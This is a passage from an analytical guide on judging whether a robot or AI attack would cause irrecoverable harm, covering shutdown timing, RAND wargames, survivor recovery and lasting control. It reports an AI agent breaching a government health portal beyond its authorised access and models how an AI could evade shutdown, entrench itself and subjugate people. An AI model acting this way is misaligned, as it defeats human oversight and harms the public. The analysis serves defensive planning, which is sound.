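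Forced labour has been used on this scale before. In 1944, more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them forced labourers, made up about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce and helped to produce its weapons. But the regime also had millions of willing citizens to supervise these workers. A human group directing robots would already have some supporters, while an AI system acting alone would have to recruit them.

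After a victory, an AI might not need to threaten most people to make them work. Many would keep working for a wage or to keep their own town's electricity on, and some might not know who ultimately gave the orders. AI Impacts is probably right that an AI would struggle to persuade every chip engineer in the world, but a victorious AI would not need to persuade them if it controlled their food.

Workers can resist by striking, sabotaging machines or withholding what they know, options people would not have in a fully automated economy. Chip engineers have unwritten expertise that makes them hard to replace and makes it hard for a guard to tell a deliberate fault from a real one. A classifier who finds that the robots depend on people should check how many workers they need, where those workers are, and whether they could refuse to work without their families starving. If they could not refuse,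 robot rule could last far longer than the attrition calculation suggests, and P(no recovery if not stopped) should be higher.

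## Organising a shutdown in time

A way of shutting down the robots counts only if people can use it before the robots have entrenched themselves, because a shutdown that would disable every robot one day may achieve nothing a few days later. To act in time, people have to notice the attack, agree on its source, find someone with the authority to order the shutdown, and carry out the order.

### Comparing the two times

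A lever is in time if:

Detection time + decision time + execution time < time the attacker needs

Detection time starts with the attacker's first hostile step, which may be a quiet intrusion weeks before any robot moves, and ends when the defenders recognise it. Decision time covers working out who is responsible and getting an order from someone entitled to give it. Execution time ends when the shutdown measure has taken effect. The attacker's time runs from the same first hostile step until the shutdown measure would no longer work.

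How long the attacker needs to block a shutdown depends on the method. Staff may have only minutes to press stop buttons before robots drive them out of the building. A manufacturer can send a remote stop until the attacker changes the passwords. Cutting mains power is most useful before the attacker has its own generators and fuel, while cutting production can stay useful for years.

Suppose an attacker hijacks 10,000 delivery robots and needs 48 hours to move them to sites with generators. People take 12 hours to recognise the hijacking, 24 to agree to cut the power to the robots' depots and 18 to do it. That takes 54 hours in total, which is six hours too late. Halving the decision time would reduce the total to 42 hours, and the power cut would work. Halving the detection time would save only six hours and leave no margin. Crews could also save time by travelling to the depots while ministers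 are still deliberating.

Nobody will know these times exactly, so the classifier needs a probability that the lever is in time. If a cut has a 40% chance of being in time, and a 90% chance of working if it is, its overall chance of working is 36%, and the estimate of P(stopped) should use that figure.

### A breach that took 83 days to report

An incident in Australia shows how long detection can take, although it involved no robots. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It read public and non-public files, but the government did not believe these included personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits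 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, based on documents released to the Australian parliament. It dates the breach to 19 June because it uses Australian time.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
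| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the security flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only while reviewing old training incidents, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that hack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

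OpenAI took about four more weeks to report the breach after recording it. The company emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

People would notice robots killing people in the street far sooner than this. The Medicare breach is a better guide to the quiet stage of an attack, when an intruder might be inside a robot maker's update system but has not yet moved a robot. An attacker who needed a month for that stage would have finished long before anyone sent an email. But one case cannot establish a typical delay, and OpenAI has since become faster. After it began monitoring its training runs in real time, it told the New South Wales government about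 another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND studied how American officials might decide what to do once people have noticed an attack, using an exercise called Robot Insurgency that it ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

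The scenario had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar reports were coming in from around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

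Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied widely between runs, from one with only officials to another with a single official among its 12 players.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was attacking. If they thought it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could be worse than a delay.

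They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. People can therefore take some steps before they have identified the attacker, such as pressing the stop button on a hijacked warehouse robot. But asking a robot's owner to send a stop command is risky if the owner might be the attacker.

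In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and connected infrastructure. They also had no list of systems to disconnect, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. These sectors, such as energy and transport, are too broad for a crew to know what to disconnect.

The players wanted to be able to shut down selected systems in cooperation with the companies that make and operate them. Many of the robots might be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad. This worsens the problem of identifying the attacker. A government that suspected China might have to ask Chinese manufacturers to stop their robots, and would then have to decide whether to trust the software the manufacturers sent.

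Players in two runs also discussed what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players didn't reach agreement in either run.

The exercises record informed judgement, but nobody disconnected a robot or timed an order, so the players' doubts do not prove that a wide shutdown would fail. The scenario also encouraged pessimism, because the agents had spread around the world by the second turn. The missing list is stronger evidence, since experienced officials would have known where to look for one. However, Smith and colleagues do not name Homeland Security among the departments they invited, and that department may know more about such systems than the players did.

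The authority to order a shutdown can also be missing. Two members of the US Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would let Homeland Security order AI companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. A supporter quoted in the same source said that no law guaranteed developers could do this. An emergency order would help against robots that depend on a model the company still controls, but probably not against robots running a stolen copy.

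### What makes a system hard to unplug

A powerful AI system runs on many computers, so it has no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after British foreign ministry officials asked him that question. He describes six properties that make a system hard to shut down, and argues that any one of them could be sufficient on its own if the system has enough of it. The last column of the table relates each property to the time comparison.

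| Property | Meaning | Effect on the times |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Shortens the attacker's time |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its growing power or harmful aims | Lengthens detection |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Lengthens execution |
| Dependence | People rely on it, so losing it would hurt them | Lengthens the decision |
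| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | Lengthens the decision and execution |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Lengthens execution, more so each day |

Better organisation helps least against rapidity. Sourbut sees no real remedy except anticipating the danger and building such systems cautiously, and thinks faster shutdown mechanisms might help a little. A government that cuts its decision time from two days to one is still far too slow if an attacker needs only an hour. Robots have physical limits that software does not, which gives people some extra time. An AI system can copy itself to another city in minutes, but a humanoid walking at 5 km/h takes two hours to cover 10 km.

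Shutting down a system that people rely on does damage, and those who would suffer have a reason to oppose it. This is why Sourbut asks who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?" Suppose a hijacker takes over the driverless lorries that bring a city most of its food. The government might want to stop all of them, while shopkeepers and the haulage company argue for stopping only those that have already attacked someone. Both sides could have good reasons, and they could still be arguing when it is too late for a shutdown to work.

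Sourbut expects dependence to cause problems sooner than most of the other properties. He thinks emotional attachment and misplaced concern for AI welfare could create as much resistance as economic need. A family might refuse to switch off a humanoid that has cared for a grandparent for years, even after the government warns that the network of the robot's maker is compromised.

An expansionist AI system becomes harder to shut down with each day of delay. If it runs on 100 computers and the number doubles daily, it will be on about 100,000 after ten days. Robots cannot multiply that fast because factories have to build them. The software's faster growth is a good reason to isolate the data centres early, while there are still few copies to find. Sourbut's account rests on arguments and analogies with other systems, so it can help a classifier look for likely delays but not quantify them.

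### The order of the levers

Some levers depend on things that others destroy. A remote stop needs a working link to the robot, and repair crews need telephones that a blackout will silence. In most attacks, this order would waste the least:

1. Open communication channels for people that do not share a network with the robots.
2. Send stop commands to every robot that might obey them.
3. Cut the robots' links, before the attacker can restart those that stopped.
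4. Disconnect the robots' charging sites and remove or disable the robots that have stopped.
5. Cut power to a region or a whole grid only if the attack continues and people can endure the blackout for longer than the robots can.

Stopping deliveries of parts can begin at the same time as the first step, because it takes a long time to have an effect and rarely interferes with the other steps.

The separate channels come first because every other step needs coordination. Players in one RAND run pointed out that a rogue AI like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If defenders use the same mobile network as the robots, they have to choose between cutting off their own crews and leaving the attacker connected. The attacker might also read their messages or send false orders. Dedicated radios and printed contact lists would avoid much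 of this, as long as crews have them before the attack.

Reversing the second and third steps could leave more robots running. Suppose that 60% of a fleet of 10,000 robots would obey a stop command, and that half of all the robots, whether or not they obey commands, halt when they lose their link. If people send the command first, 6,000 robots stop. Cutting the links then stops half of the other 4,000, which leaves 2,000 running. If people cut the links first, 5,000 robots stop, but the command can no longer reach the rest, so 5,000 keep running. The real difference may be smaller, since an attacker who has disabled the stop command has probably also changed what the robots do without a link.

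A country can make the same mistake if it disconnects itself from the internet to isolate an attacker, because foreign manufacturers can then no longer send stop commands to their robots there. It should first ask the manufacturers to send those commands, unless they might be behind the attack.

If the attacker controls the server that sends the commands, a stop command will probably fail and will also warn the attacker, so people should cut the links at once without sending one first. Robots with a heartbeat stop will halt when the link is cut, so they need no separate command. For other robots, defenders could send the stop command, wait for a short fixed time, such as ten minutes, and then cut the links even if many robots are still running.

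Cutting power to a whole grid too early can also make more targeted measures harder to use. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, mobile calls typically kept working for about four hours. In a similar blackout during a robot attack, crews still looking for charging sites after that would have trouble reporting what they found, while an attacker with generators could keep charging its robots.

Charging sites also need to go offline together. Suppose 10,000 robots share 200 sites, each with ten fast chargers, and each charger can keep eleven robots working. The fleet needs only 91 sites, so crews could close 109 without reducing the number of robots at work. At 40 sites a day, they would spend more than two and a half days achieving almost nothing, and the attacker would have time to defend the remaining sites. Crews would do better to get into position first and then disconnect all the sites within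 the same hour.

### Preparations that save time

| Delay | Preparation | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Real-time monitoring of AI agents and robot fleets | False alarms; a capable attacker may evade it |
| Detection | A legal duty to report incidents quickly | Covers only incidents that a company has noticed |
| Detection | An emergency contact that someone answers day and night | Staff costs |
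| Decision | Rules on who may use each lever without asking | Someone may use a lever by mistake or misuse it |
| Decision | Specialists who can quickly analyse an AI system and trace its source | Most of the experts work for AI companies |
| Decision | Contacts with other governments, including rivals | They may be behind the attack |
| Execution | A current list of robots, charging sites and data centres | Valuable to an attacker who steals it |
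| Execution | Agreements with manufacturers at home and abroad | A hostile government could block a foreign maker |
| Execution | Switches that crews can operate by hand | Crews have to reach them |

Australia plans to make some of these compulsory. The government announced in November 2026 that companies developing the most advanced AI would have to quickly report incidents to it and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose large penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

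A reporting duty would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had told the government on the day its security team recorded the breach, the government would have known roughly 29 days sooner. The other 54 of the 83 days passed before the security team made that record, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. Once the email had arrived, an emergency telephone line would have saved another day and a half.

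Faster decisions also raise the risk of acting on a false alarm. If a thousand robot sites each have one false alarm every ten years, the country will have about a hundred a year, or two a week. That is tolerable if each alarm stops one warehouse for an hour, but not if it can trigger a national blackout. Site managers could therefore have standing permission to stop their own robots, while ministers keep control of the grid. In case a minister is behind the attack, the rules also need to name someone outside the government's chain of command who can act.

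A classifier can get better estimates of these times from drills. RAND intends to repeat its exercise with more carefully developed plans, and may give players tools such as rapid attribution. This could show whether the tools help people decide, but measuring execution time requires real equipment. An electricity company could send crews to 20 charging sites one night without warning, have them disconnect the chargers by hand and record how long the slowest crew took.

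## Judging whether survivors could rebuild

If people stop the robots in time, the classifier still has to estimate P(no recovery if stopped), the chance that the survivors never rebuild even though no machine is preventing them. Writers on this subject are often vague about what "recovery" means. A reasonable standard is a stable or growing society that can keep improving its technology and changing how it is governed. Recovery can be slow. Survivors who farmed by hand for three centuries and then industrialised again would count as having recovered, because they would never have lost the ability to rebuild.

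### What recovery needs

| Requirement | What the attack or the shutdown could take away | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whole regions, or most people of working age | Number, ages, sexes and location of survivors |
| Food | Fertiliser, tractor fuel, transport, cold storage | Stored grain, seed, livestock, people who can farm |
| Tools | Workshops, vehicles, spare parts | Hand tools, and machines that work without a network |
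| Knowledge | Specialists, and records held in data centres | Printed manuals, surviving teachers and technicians |
| Energy | Power stations, transformers, fuel deliveries | Local grids, hydroelectric plants, fuel stocks, firewood |
| Social order | Governments, courts, trust between groups | Who can share out food and settle disputes |

Survivors can make up for some shortages by replacing tractors with hand labour, if enough people are left, and by taking metal from empty buildings instead of mining it. Energy shortages may be harder to make up for, because people have already extracted much of the easiest coal and oil to reach. Food has no substitute, and people without fuel would get little use from a grain store 300 km away, even a full one.

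Unlike a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, a robot attack would not darken the sky, so the weather and soil would be as good for farming as before unless the attack also started enormous fires. The shutdown could do more damage than the robots. For example, some of the world's approximately 440 civilian nuclear reactors rely on backup generators to pump cooling water, so a very long blackout could contaminate land that the survivors needed.

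### Rodriguez's three cases

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) imagined that the world's food, water, power, transport and government had all failed for more than six months. She asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
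|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez begins with the supplies left in shops, warehouses and homes, which would give survivors a "grace period" in which to learn to feed themselves. Four billion people would use them up in several months to a year, and she expects violent competition during that time. Hundreds of millions might live on them for up to a decade or more. For 800,000 people there would be enough for at least 50 years, so the supplies would spoil before they ran out.

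Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of those who survived to be able to carry on. Others would have to learn to feed themselves. European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well, because they did not know how to find or prepare the food around them. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved several of these expeditions, and found almost all of them or close substitutes.

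The last step is about independence. If each of *n* groups of survivors has a chance *q* of dying out, and their fates are unconnected, then:

P(all groups die out) = *q*ⁿ

If 800 groups of survivors each have a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This formula treats the groups' fates as independent, because a local disaster such as a drought in Peru would not kill people in Kenya. Rodriguez acknowledges that the groups would share some dangers, such as a colder climate, and that the formula then underestimates the chance of extinction.

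The evidence for this is weak. Rodriguez calls her essay a first step, says she spent from under one hour to ten hours on each part, and warns that her sources for the supply estimates are particularly poor. She also leaves out permanent stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe, so even a perfect answer to her question would give only part of P(no recovery if stopped).

### How few people would be enough

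A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to last for many generations. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives her figure as 300. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published this interview with her, thinks she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, which suggests that few people have studied it.

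The main assumption is genetic. In a very small group, relatives soon have children together and harmful inherited conditions become more common. A rule of thumb in conservation biology asks for an effective population of 50 to limit this in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term, and some biologists would double both numbers. The effective population is usually smaller than the number of people, partly because of an uneven balance of the sexes:

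Effective population = 4 × men × women / (men + women)

A group with 250 men and 250 women has an effective population of 500. If 450 men and 50 women survived at a military base, their effective population would be only 180, and lower if some were too old to have children.

Falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely but not certain. Rodriguez cites research finding that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population has higher rates of several inherited diseases, but it grew rapidly. But those 350 people lived among millions of others who grew food and made tools, work that the last 350 people on Earth would have to do themselves.

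The lower limit from genetics is much too low for planning. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, because bad harvests and disease could then wipe out the remaining groups. Survivors also have to be close enough to meet. If 800,000 people lived in evenly spread bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez expects them to find each other within a generation, using roads, beacon fires and perhaps home-made radios.

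### Disagreements about food and fighting

Some readers who commented on Rodriguez's essay found it too pessimistic, and others found it too optimistic. One thought she was too pessimistic about food, arguing that if half of all people died and the buildings stood, the survivors would need half as much food and could farm the best half of the land. They could also eat the world's livestock, including about a billion cattle. The reader thought survivors without industry should be compared with farmers in preindustrial Europe, who supported far more people per square kilometre than hunting and gathering can.

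Another reader doubted that workers would turn up during a pandemic that looked likely to kill half the population. If they stayed at home, the power stations and waterworks would fail. Modern crops might also do worse than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. Starving people could then hunt and gather so much that they wiped out the plants and animals that might have fed a smaller population.

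The worry that workers will stay away is strongest while the robots are still active. Once people know the robots have stopped, they have strong reason to return to work, so the optimistic reader seems closer to the truth on this half of the test. The exception is a place where the shutdown has wrecked the power grid, because willing workers would have nothing to operate.

The objections about violence are harder to answer. Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over supplies until there is enough for those still alive, and then mostly stop, because fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. But people also fight for power or revenge. Two groups that both want peace may still go to war if each fears the other will strike first, which political scientists call a security dilemma. One reader suggested that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because groups that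 keep some industry can still use weapons of mass destruction.

Survivors of a robot attack would have particular reasons to fight each other. They might blame a foreign government, rightly or wrongly, for sending the machines, and anyone who could restart the thousands of disabled robots left behind could use them as weapons. Such a war would probably not kill everyone, but it could destroy the institutions and workshops that recovery depends on.

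### What 99% mortality would leave

Suppose a robot attack kills 99% of 8 billion people before the machines are disabled. About 80 million people would be left, roughly the population of Germany. This scenario lies between Rodriguez's second and third cases, but without the global cooling in those cases, the survivors could farm more easily than in either. Food stocks that would last 4 billion people six months would in theory feed 80 million for 25 years. If the survivors lived in 800 groups of 100,000, and each group had an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would again be about 1 in 3,000.

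That makes extinction very unlikely, but whether the survivors would rebuild depends heavily on who and where they are. They might all live in one region that the robots never reached, with its farms, universities and government intact. Such a region would resemble a medium-sized country that had lost its trading partners. It would run short of many things but could start sending out repair crews within months.

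If the robots killed 99 of every 100 people everywhere, a town of 50,000 would have 500 people left, and a power station with 300 staff would have about three. If only 100 people in the world knew how to do some essential job, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them survived. Any who did survive might be on a different continent from the people who needed them, with no way of finding out that they were needed. The deaths would probably not be random, since an attacker would have good reason to kill engineers and officials first.

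Regrowth would be slow in either case. At 1% a year, 80 million people would take about 250 years to reach one billion, the world's population in the early nineteenth century, and about 460 years to reach 8 billion. Archaeological data suggest that early societies took 100 to 500 years to recover from most population declines, though those declines were presumably much smaller than 99%. Steady growth is not guaranteed, since birth rates in many countries are already too low to replace the population. If technical progress depends on how many people work on it, a small population would also advance slowly.

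Rodriguez discussed the danger of indefinite technological stagnation in a separate essay, and a classifier should also assess it separately from extinction. For the same death toll, it would be reasonable to set P(no recovery if stopped) several times higher when the survivors are evenly scattered than when one region is spared.

### When hostile machines remain

Most of the reasons for optimism so far assume that nobody is trying to kill the survivors. If people have missed the deadline for stopping the robots, the classifier has to estimate P(no recovery if not stopped) instead and reconsider each of those reasons.

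The assumption that groups live or die independently is the first to fail, since one fleet under one command can threaten all of them. Let *c* be the chance that the machines find and kill every group:

P(all groups die out) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If *c* is 5%, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, no matter how many groups there are. The 1 in 3,000 from the earlier calculation adds very little to that chance.

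The size of *c* depends on whether the machines last long enough to search. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Suppose that 10,000 drones each inspect 100 square kilometres a day, and that each pass over the land finds half of the remaining groups. One pass takes about five months. If the fleet loses 10% of its drones a month and gets no new ones, it will complete only about two passes before almost all its drones are gone, and it will miss a quarter of the groups. A fleet that replaces its losses would probably have found the last of 80,000 groups after 17 passes, or about seven years. Dispersal therefore protects people well against machines that are wearing out, but much less well if factories can still replace the machines.

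These inputs are invented, and real people would hide or fight back. They could live in forests, caves or cellars, move at night, or shoot down drones. But hiding conflicts with recovery. A community that is rebuilding produces ploughed fields, smoke, lights and radio signals, all of which can be detected from the air or from a distance. The roads, beacon fires and radios that would help Rodriguez's scattered bands to meet would also lead machines to them. Groups might then stay small and apart for generations, and some would fall below the minimum viable population. Rodriguez worried that fear of disease might keep groups apart but expected it to fade within years or decades, whereas fear of robots would last as long as the robots did.

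The grace period also shrinks. The robots would probably guard warehouses and fuel depots, so survivors might not be able to reach supplies that would otherwise be sufficient.

Salvaged electronics could also endanger survivors. A RAND paper on robots and advanced AI warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming hostile. A salvaged tractor, phone or generator controller might likewise contain altered software, and could report the survivors' position or stop working when they needed it. Equipment with no radio or software, such as a hand pump or an old diesel engine, would be safer. Even after a victory, survivors could not fully trust the machines they needed for rebuilding until somebody had checked or replaced the software.

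A classifier who assigns a low P(no recovery if not stopped) should be able to name the specific weakness that would let people rebuild. For example, the machines might control only some regions, or ignore people who stayed away from their power stations.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. It then tried to disprove this. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and counted only the death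 of every human as extinction.

The team examined three dangers that people often regard as existential:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, Vermeer thinks that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by this route.
- **Engineered disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
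- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some habitable places, but far stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people to get their help and avoid detection, and keep working without human maintainers, which would require something close to a self-sufficient machine economy.

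This study has no separate robot scenario, but robots appear in it as a means of completing the extinction. In the disease scenario, the AI needs either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world, and it must then deal with the isolated groups that are left. The study therefore supports the view that human numbers and dispersal make extinction hard, but its evidence mostly concerns weapons that destroy places or spread from person to person, rather than machines that could search for people.

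The report also describes two ways an attack could still lead to extinction. An attacker could combine several methods, so that one killed people whom another had missed. A small surviving population would also be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", as The Sociable quotes the report, so extinction could follow long after the attack. Rodriguez did not cover this second risk, because she excluded later catastrophes.

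### The reply to RAND

According to a published reply, the study is overconfident because RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods, and because people cannot predict the plans of something far more intelligent than they are. This is a fair objection to any general claim that AI could not kill everyone, since three cases cannot cover every possibility. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) aims to classify a wider range of events, including those that kill *almost* all humans. But the reply does not describe a fourth method in detail, and a reader who commented on it asked for a concrete counterexample. Without one, the reply weakens RAND's conclusion but does not establish the opposite.

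The reply's better argument is about outcomes short of extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was followed by the country's surrender. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could exterminate people later, by any means and at any speed. It might need even less force if it could manipulate the news or pay people to work for it.

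This criticism is only partly fair to RAND's answer to its own question, because the team had deliberately limited itself to extinction. It does apply to the recovery test. Permanent subjugation is also an existential catastrophe, so reading "extinction is hard" as "existential catastrophe is hard" would be a serious mistake. However, the reply needs evidence that a conqueror can keep control permanently, and the Dutch example shows only that one can take control without killing many people. The occupation lasted five years and ended because armies arrived from outside. The comparison would be more worrying if robots held every country, because there would be no outside army to intervene.

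The two sides also disagree about robots. In its disease scenario, RAND assumes that capable robots would have to be common unless people helped. According to the reply, such robots may not be far off, and an AI could hire or trick people instead. RAND partly allows for this by listing persuasion among the four capabilities. The commenter who had asked for a counterexample thinks existing drones are probably good enough for an advanced AI to use in such an attack.

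The war in Ukraine shows that drones could plausibly deliver weapons to known positions, but not that they could find people hiding indoors or underground, which is much harder. A fleet without fresh supplies would also probably stop reaching isolated groups while many of them still had food.

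## Identifying the conditions that make harm irrecoverable

Harm is irrecoverable only if the survivors have no realistic way to recover. A robot attack could cause such harm in four ways, and one may lead to another. For example, an attacker that controls the world could later exterminate people.

| Route | What it requires | What would leave a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Weapons that reach every group and keep working until the last one is dead | Groups that the attacker cannot find or reach |
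| Holding survivors down indefinitely | Energy, repair, surveillance and force that people cannot interrupt | One of these that people could cut off for long enough |
| Damage that prevents rebuilding | Worldwide loss of something that survivors cannot replace or wait for | An undamaged region, or damage that heals in time |
| Losing control with few deaths | Taking or disabling every shutdown lever before people react, then keeping control | A lever that the attacker has missed |

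### Killing everyone

To cause extinction, an attacker has to reach the last few people as well as most of the world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat these as separate steps, and each might need a different weapon. For example, an AI that had killed nearly everyone with a combination of pathogens could send robots after the communities that had isolated themselves.

The robots would need energy and repairs only until they had killed the last group of survivors, so a large enough stock of solar panels and spare parts might be enough, even without a self-sufficient machine economy.

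An attacker that kept control would also be in "no hurry" to kill everyone, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the reply to Vermeer's team. A slow extermination therefore also has to meet the conditions for keeping survivors subdued.

### Damage that outlasts the robots

Some damage would continue after every robot had stopped. The strongest greenhouse gases, which Vermeer's team called a true extinction threat, stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would be enough to cause extinction. An attacker that controlled enough chemical plants and evaded international monitoring could release that much gas, and defeating it afterward would not change the outcome.

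People could also do lasting damage while fighting the robots. Vermeer considered using electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system. A program that attacked an AI on computers around the world might also wreck the control systems of waterworks and power stations.

Most such damage would not be permanent. If a country's transformers took ten years to replace, many people might die, but the survivors could farm by hand. The loss would be permanent only if the damage affected every region and either killed the remaining people or lasted until they could no longer rebuild. Vermeer thinks none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is mildly reassuring about countermeasures, but it concerns only extinction, which would not include a war that left scattered survivors on permanently ruined land.

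### Losing control with few deaths

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks of AI. Suppose an AI system already runs the update servers of the main robot makers, the command links for several armies' drones and the power stations that supply its data centres. It kills two hundred people in control rooms one morning, and by evening nobody can stop it.

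Whether the attack was an existential catastrophe depends on whether the AI can keep what it has taken. An intact population makes this harder because eight billion people are difficult to watch, but also easier because the technicians who keep the machines running are still alive.

Survivors' hopes of recovery are poor evidence that recovery is possible. Greaves describes a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent but only its inner circle knows. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and that people who discovered the truth later would only be learning of it. Anyone classifying the harm should therefore ask what a resistance movement could cut off, regardless of what its members believe about their chances.

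### What lasting control requires

The argument that lasting control needs energy, repair, surveillance and force has six steps:

1. People who have lost their freedom, or their descendants, will try to regain it. The attacker has to defeat every serious attempt for as long as its control is to last.
2. To defeat an attempt, it needs force that can arrive before the attempt succeeds.
3. It has to know where to send that force, which requires surveillance. Without it, the attacker would have to guard every important place at once.
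4. The robots, sensors and computers that do this work need energy every day.
5. They also break, so the attacker needs a way to repair or replace them.
6. If people can interrupt any one of the four for longer than the attacker's reserves last, the others begin to fail. A fleet without energy cannot watch or fight, and one without surveillance cannot protect its power lines.

The weakest assumption is that people will keep trying to recover. A regime might keep them content, or raise children who never learn that life was once different. It would then need much less force, but it would still need surveillance to detect growing discontent.

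"Indefinitely" is a demanding standard. Suppose that energy, repair, surveillance and force each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing badly enough for people to break free. The chance that control lasts a century is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%, but the chance that it lasts a thousand years is under 2%. For control to have an even chance of lasting a million years, each of the four would need a yearly failure rate of about 1 in 6 million. The calculation assumes that the rate never changes, but a regime that learned from each near miss could become less likely to fail over time.

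Other conditions make lasting control more likely without being essential to it:

| Condition | Necessary or helpful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
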